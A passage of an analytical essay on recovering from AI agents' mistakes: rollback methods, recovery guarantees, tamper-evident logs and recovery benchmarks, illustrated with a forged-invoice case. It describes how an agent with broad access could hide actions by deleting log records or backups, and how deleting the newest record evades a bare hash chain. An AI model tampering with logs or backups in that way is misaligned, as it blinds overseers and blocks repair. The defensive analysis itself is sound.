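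However, the taxi agent doesn't seem to have learned to avoid illegal actions. It averaged 111.5 rollbacks per round, about the same as the number of illegal actions under plain Q-learning. It probably kept attempting them, and the simulator cancelled them. The published averages add up only if cancelled actions carried no penalty. With the usual 10-point penalty for each, the agent's score would have been about −1,682, slightly worse than without rollback.

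Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a safe way to return to the previous state, which is realistic in a simulated grid but can be difficult in real systems. A real taxi can drive back for a passenger it has left in the wrong street, but the passenger may already have missed a train. A robot could still partly use the idea by trying an action in a simulation first and carrying it out only if the result looked acceptable. This would catch only mistakes the simulation could represent, so if the simulation had no air hose in it, the robot would not foresee the hose getting caught.

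## Can recovery be guaranteed?

A guarantee of recovery is a stronger claim than a success rate, which describes how often recovery has worked so far, because it covers every case within its terms, including cases nobody has tried. For an AI agent, it would mean that if someone finds within a stated time that a covered action was wrong, the operator can bring everything the action affected to the state it would have had without the action, or to a substitute that the affected people accept. The recovery would also have to preserve legitimate later work.

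In the notation used earlier, *s* is the state before the agent's action *a*, and *w* is the later work. Let *rec* be the recovery procedure, and let Acc(*x*) be the set containing *x* and every state that the affected people would accept in its place. The guarantee is then

*rec*(*w*(*a*(*s*))) ∈ Acc(*w*(*s*)) for every covered *a* and every possible *w*.

An operator who makes this promise needs seven conditions to hold. The invoice example shows what can happen when one of them fails.

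| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A complete log | The agent changed S's account through a tool that nobody logged. The company recovers the 4,000 and then pays the thief again. |
| Intact backups that the agent can't alter | While freeing up disk space, the agent deleted every old copy of the supplier file, so the company can't restore S's account number from its own files. |
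| Correct dependencies | The graph has no arrow from S's account to the payment. The company corrects the account but never asks for the money back. |
| An inverse or accepted compensation for every effect | The outsider has read S's contract. |
| Authority over every affected system | The company can ask the thief's bank to return the money but can't order it to. |
| Protection for later work | An employee has entered a newer account number for S, and the restoration overwrites it. |
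| A check of the result | The bank accepts the recall request, and the company closes the case although no money has arrived. |

The agent's authority also has to last until the repair. If its login for a supplier's website has expired by then, it can't cancel the order it placed there. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that tested rolling back outside effects after an agent's authority had lapsed.

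### Tampering with logs and backups

An attacker, or an agent with broad access to the company's computers, can hide an action by removing it from the log. In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues note that the tracing systems they reviewed appear to write ordinary logs, which whoever runs the agent could edit, shorten or reorder. A developer can use such a log to look for a fault, but a bank has little reason to return money based on a log that the company could have rewritten.

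A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. Each record contains a short code calculated from the record before it, so if someone deletes or changes a record, the code in the next one no longer matches. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* reports 2,000 trials in which a program deleted one record at random from such a log. The chain revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the log, where no later record held a code to compare. When the system also signed a statement identifying the latest record, it detected every deletion.

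The figure of 88.2 per cent applies to random deletions. An attacker who always deleted the newest record would escape detection by a bare chain every time. Signed statements protect only the records that existed when the system made the latest statement, and they fail if the attacker steals the signing key or suppresses the statements. Detecting a deletion doesn't restore the record, so the company would know that the agent had done something else that afternoon, but not what. A log that nobody has altered can still be wrong if the system recorded a dependency incorrectly in the first place.

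Backups need similar protection, because an agent that can delete both a file and its saved copies can make a reversible mistake permanent. Asking a model to reconstruct the missing original is a poor substitute for a backup. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), researchers hid an agent's old instructions and asked the program that had changed them to write an undo. The undo didn't restore the agent's original behaviour, but a saved copy did. The researchers tried only three closely related undos and tested them on different tasks from the saved copy, so the comparison is rough.

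### Checking the damage itself

Checking only whether the agent finished its task can miss damage from earlier mistakes. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes that agents had made without prompting from the researchers. They restored the situation just after each mistake and let various models continue. In simulated personal apps, 84 of these runs completed the task, but 40 of the 84 left the original mistake, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

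Some repairs also didn't last. On one group of tasks, openly available models with a repair plan corrected the mistake in 57 runs but later undid the correction in 10 of them. The company should therefore check S's account number after the agent has finished all its work, not just after the agent has corrected the number.

Complete recovery was rare. It required a model to fix the mistake, finish the task and tell the user, if there was one, what had gone wrong. The best of 12 models managed this in 16 per cent of cases without help and 27 per cent with a repair plan. Before running any model, Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the mistakes and proved that the available tools could not fix another 15. They could not determine whether the remaining 57 were fixable.

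### The irreversibility cost principle

Zhai and colleagues offer a theory of what limits recovery. They consider a user who changes a request while the agent is working, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has emailed a proposal for the dinner. The theory can also cover the forged note if we treat "S's account number has not changed" as the new request.

Their irreversibility cost principle gives the cost of dealing with an earlier action that conflicts with the new request:

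- An idempotent action costs nothing, because in their usage it left the outside world unchanged.
- A reversible action costs as much as running its inverse, which is usually little.
- A compensable action always costs something, however capable the agent is.
- An irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new request in full.

On this view, developers can reduce the unavoidable losses by improving the tools, but not by improving the model. For example, they could add a cancel function or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last.

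To compare tasks, Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio as

*ρ* = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / (all tools available for the task).

They infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* actions with unavoidable costs.

Their method for deciding how far to go back is called earliest-conflict rollback:

1. The software goes through the compensable and irreversible actions from the beginning, and a language model judges whether each one fits the new request.
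2. It stops at the first action that doesn't fit, at step *i*.
3. It undoes or compensates for everything from step *i* onwards, as far as it can.
4. It cuts the agent's context back to step *i* − 1, and the agent makes a new plan.

Zhai and colleagues prove that *i* − 1 is the best place to return to, given three assumptions:

- The work up to any step fits the new request exactly when all its compensable and irreversible actions do.
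- Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Going back further never wastes less work.

The proof is that the agent can't keep step *i*, so it has to return to step *i* − 1 or earlier, and going back further than *i* − 1 never saves anything.

### What the experiment showed

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on event planning, travel and publishing tasks with simulated tools. They ran each of seven methods 144 times using DeepSeek-V3, and another instance of the model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows five of the methods. Tokens are the units of text a model processes.

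| Method | Score | Steps wasted | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the new request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Agent receives the new request but undoes nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Agent ignores the new request | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Rollback wasted 14.6 times fewer steps than a full restart, and their scores did not differ significantly. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in score, from a slightly larger set of runs, was −0.27 to 0.05, so a modest loss of quality remains possible. Rollback also used 17 per cent more tokens. The theory does not count the work needed to finish the task after a rollback, so it would not show this increase.

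The test suited the method because the new request always arrived just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it. There was usually one step to undo and eight earlier steps to keep. The invoice company, by contrast, might not discover the forged note until after many more payments.

It is also unclear how much undoing actions contributed. The agent that undid nothing matched or beat rollback at three of the four reversibility ratios tested. But that agent's overall average of 2.78 equals its lowest score at any ratio, so the two sets of figures either cover different runs or contain an error. With a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rollback scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for a full restart and 2.08 for ignoring the new request.

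### Where the theory falls short

The irreversibility cost principle follows from the definitions of the four classes, as stated in its proof. An action counts as irreversible only if nobody can adequately compensate for it, so an irreversible action will always block a conflicting request. The principle is a useful reminder, but it doesn't help an operator decide which class an action belongs to. Classifying actions is the harder task, judging by how often Sufi's ratings differed from the registry that he and Waghmare compiled.

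The reversibility ratio counts the tools an agent has, not how often it uses them. Suppose an agent has three reversible tools and one compensable tool, which it uses only once in a 20-step run, to email a finished report. The ratio is 0.75, so the formula gives an average of at least 5 compensable actions for a run of that length. This would be right if the agent picked its tools at random with equal probability. A company would do better to count the calls in past runs and weight them by the harm they could do.

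The formal definition of an idempotent action has a gap too. It requires running the action twice to have the same effect as running it once, but that effect can still be harmful. For example, setting S's account to the thief's number twice leaves the same wrong record as setting it once. Software that relied on this definition alone could put the change in the class that never needs undoing.

The algorithm as printed also applies inverses from the earliest action to the latest, whereas a saga runs its compensations from the latest to the earliest. If an agent changes a price from 10 to 12 and then from 12 to 15, undoing the changes in the printed order sets the price to 10 and then to 12, when it should end at 10. The tests by Zhai and colleagues would seldom have exposed this error, because they usually had only one step to undo.

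The invoice example shows a deeper problem. Suppose that after step 8 the user tells the agent that S's account number has not changed. The scan skips step 2, because the change to the company's own record is reversible, and stops at the payment in step 4. The software therefore keeps steps 1 to 3, including the false account number, and the forged note stays in the agent's context. Unless the new plan corrects the account number, the agent will pay the thief again. The software also discards step 5 and tries to take back T's correct payment, only because it came after step 4.

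The assumption that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with a new request is false in this case. Zhai and colleagues call it a reasonable approximation and suggest that the language model's check will handle exceptions, but their printed algorithm never applies that check to reversible actions.

Applying it to every action that changes something would catch step 2. But the software would return to step 1, losing the renamed reports as well as T's payment. The theorem gives the best single point to cut off a run, and no single point works well here. With a dependency graph, the company can repair what followed from step 2 and leave steps 3 and 5 alone.

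### Small failure rates add up

A large incident may require many reversals. If each of *n* reversals succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that they all succeed is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 50 reversals at 99 per cent each, that is

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61.

About two in five such incidents would leave something unrepaired. To raise the chance of complete success to 95 per cent, each reversal would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

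Real failures are rarely independent, since one bank's outage can block many refunds at once. The chance that all 50 reversals succeed could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two failures ever happen in the same incident, to 99 per cent, if failures always happen together.

Retrying failed reversals can help a great deal. If a second attempt also had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, each reversal would succeed 99.99 per cent of the time, and all 50 would succeed in 99.5 per cent of incidents. But retrying a refund is safe only if the bank can recognise a repeated request.

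### Guarantees within a boundary

A narrower guarantee is possible when one operator controls everything an action can affect. A database can guarantee that an unfinished transaction leaves no changes behind, because every change goes through the database. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, can offer a similar guarantee for its own contents. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, and cites DeltaBox, which restores the files and running programs in a sandbox. The operator still has to store checkpoints where the agent can't reach them, and the guarantee doesn't cover an email that has left the sandbox.

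*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds that none removes the need to handle effects already released to outside services. One of them, Planarian, saves local state and records a compensating action for each remote change. Its rollback therefore works only if those actions exist and succeed.

Anyone offering such a guarantee also has to define "restored". When Waghmare and Sufi tested undo procedures in Git, they compared the current branch, the staged changes, the working files and the markers of a pending merge. They left out timestamps and Git's log of earlier positions. A user who needed that log might not consider a repository exactly restored just because it passed this comparison.

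Their scheme includes a rule that makes one kind of guarantee more reliable. Before the agent acts, software must confirm that a copy has been saved, and only then may it treat the action as restorable from that copy. If saving fails, the action keeps its original classification. But the rule doesn't cover many actions. In the recorded runs they studied, agents added text to a file 59 times, and only 15 of these met the simulated conditions for a private copy. In the simulation, all 15 files could be restored exactly.

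The recovery process also needs limits. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) calls for a stopping rule, because recovery can itself repeat or stall. It also warns against silently applying an earlier approval to changed content. For example, if a manager approved a payment to S's old account, the agent shouldn't use that approval to pay a new account.

With a stopping rule, an operator could offer a weaker but more realistic guarantee. Recovery would end within a set time, and either a check would confirm the result or a person would receive a list of everything still unrepaired. The company might still not get its 4,000 back, but nobody would close the case believing that it had.

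### Recovery across organisations

When an action affects several organisations, they need a common way to identify it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a service carries out a request but the confirmation never arrives. Agents completed 83.5 per cent of runs in normal conditions. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in 46.7 per cent of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again produced duplicate effects in 53 per cent of trials.

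Attaching a unique reference to each request solved the problem where the service recognised the reference. Recovery rose from 65 to 100 per cent for simulated wire transfers and from 40 to 100 per cent for subscription renewals. A company's agent can attach a reference, but the receiving organisation has to check it, and only 3 of the 12 test workflows used services that recognised the references. The references had no effect in six others, which had no protection against duplicates. The main study used two small Llama models, though Sah and colleagues report the same gap between ordinary task performance and recovery in commercial models.

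Shared identifiers would also help investigators combine records from different organisations. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, each record carries identifiers that link it to related records, so an investigator can tell whether a record is missing or nothing happened. In tests on 1,000 synthetic workflows, reconstructions from partial records never ruled out an action that had occurred. But the paper leaves open the problem of how organisations with different access and retention rules could maintain such records together.

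They also need an interface for requesting reversals. If suppliers and banks published the pairs of tools that Perera and colleagues' system relies on, an agent would not have to guess how to cancel an order. The interface should also report how much it reversed, or the company could mistake a partial refund for a full one.

An interface doesn't oblige anyone to agree to a request. The five-plane design treats permission to take an action as permission to compensate for it later if the condition for the action no longer holds. That can work within one company's policy, but it can't oblige T to return a payment. Organisations would have to agree in advance on

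- who may request a reversal, and what evidence they must supply,
- how quickly the other side must answer,
- who pays the fees and any remaining loss, and
- what happens to people who have already relied on the transaction.

A thief won't honour such an agreement, but the thief's bank might, so the bank's duties would matter more to the invoice company than any promise from the account holder.

### Tests that would show progress

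Wang and colleagues found that none of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue scored whether an agent's records helped to repair damage. *SecondChance* is a better model for future tests, because it uses agents' own mistakes, gives every model the same starting point and scores the correction separately from the task. Several harder tests would help to establish what an operator can promise:

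- **Concurrent changes.** Another program could edit the same file or spend the same money during the rollback, which the tests by Waghmare and Sufi did not cover. Researchers could then check whether any legitimate change disappeared.
- **Failed compensations.** *UndoBench* includes a failure during compensation in its list of possible faults, but its tests cover three other points. Researchers could cut the connection halfway through a refund and see whether the agent repeats it, abandons it or finds out what happened.
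- **Tampering and expired access.** An attacker could delete the newest log record or alter a backup before the repair starts. In other trials, the agent's permissions could expire before it discovers the mistake.
- **Acceptable compensation.** *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents 50 scenarios in which an agent has caused harm, such as exposing personal data, and asks people to choose the better of two attempts at recovery. This takes human judgement into account, but the better attempt may still be inadequate. Researchers should also ask whether the affected people would accept the result.
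- **Live trials.** Zhai and colleagues leave tests with live services to future work. A company could start with small payments and test messages between organisations that have agreed to take part. It could then measure how much money came back, how long recovery took, and what damage the procedure missed.

The company would need many such trials. Even if a procedure succeeded in all of 299 independent trials, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the procedure's success rate was above 99 per cent. To claim 99.9 per cent, the rate needed for 50 reversals to all succeed 95 per cent of the time, it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.
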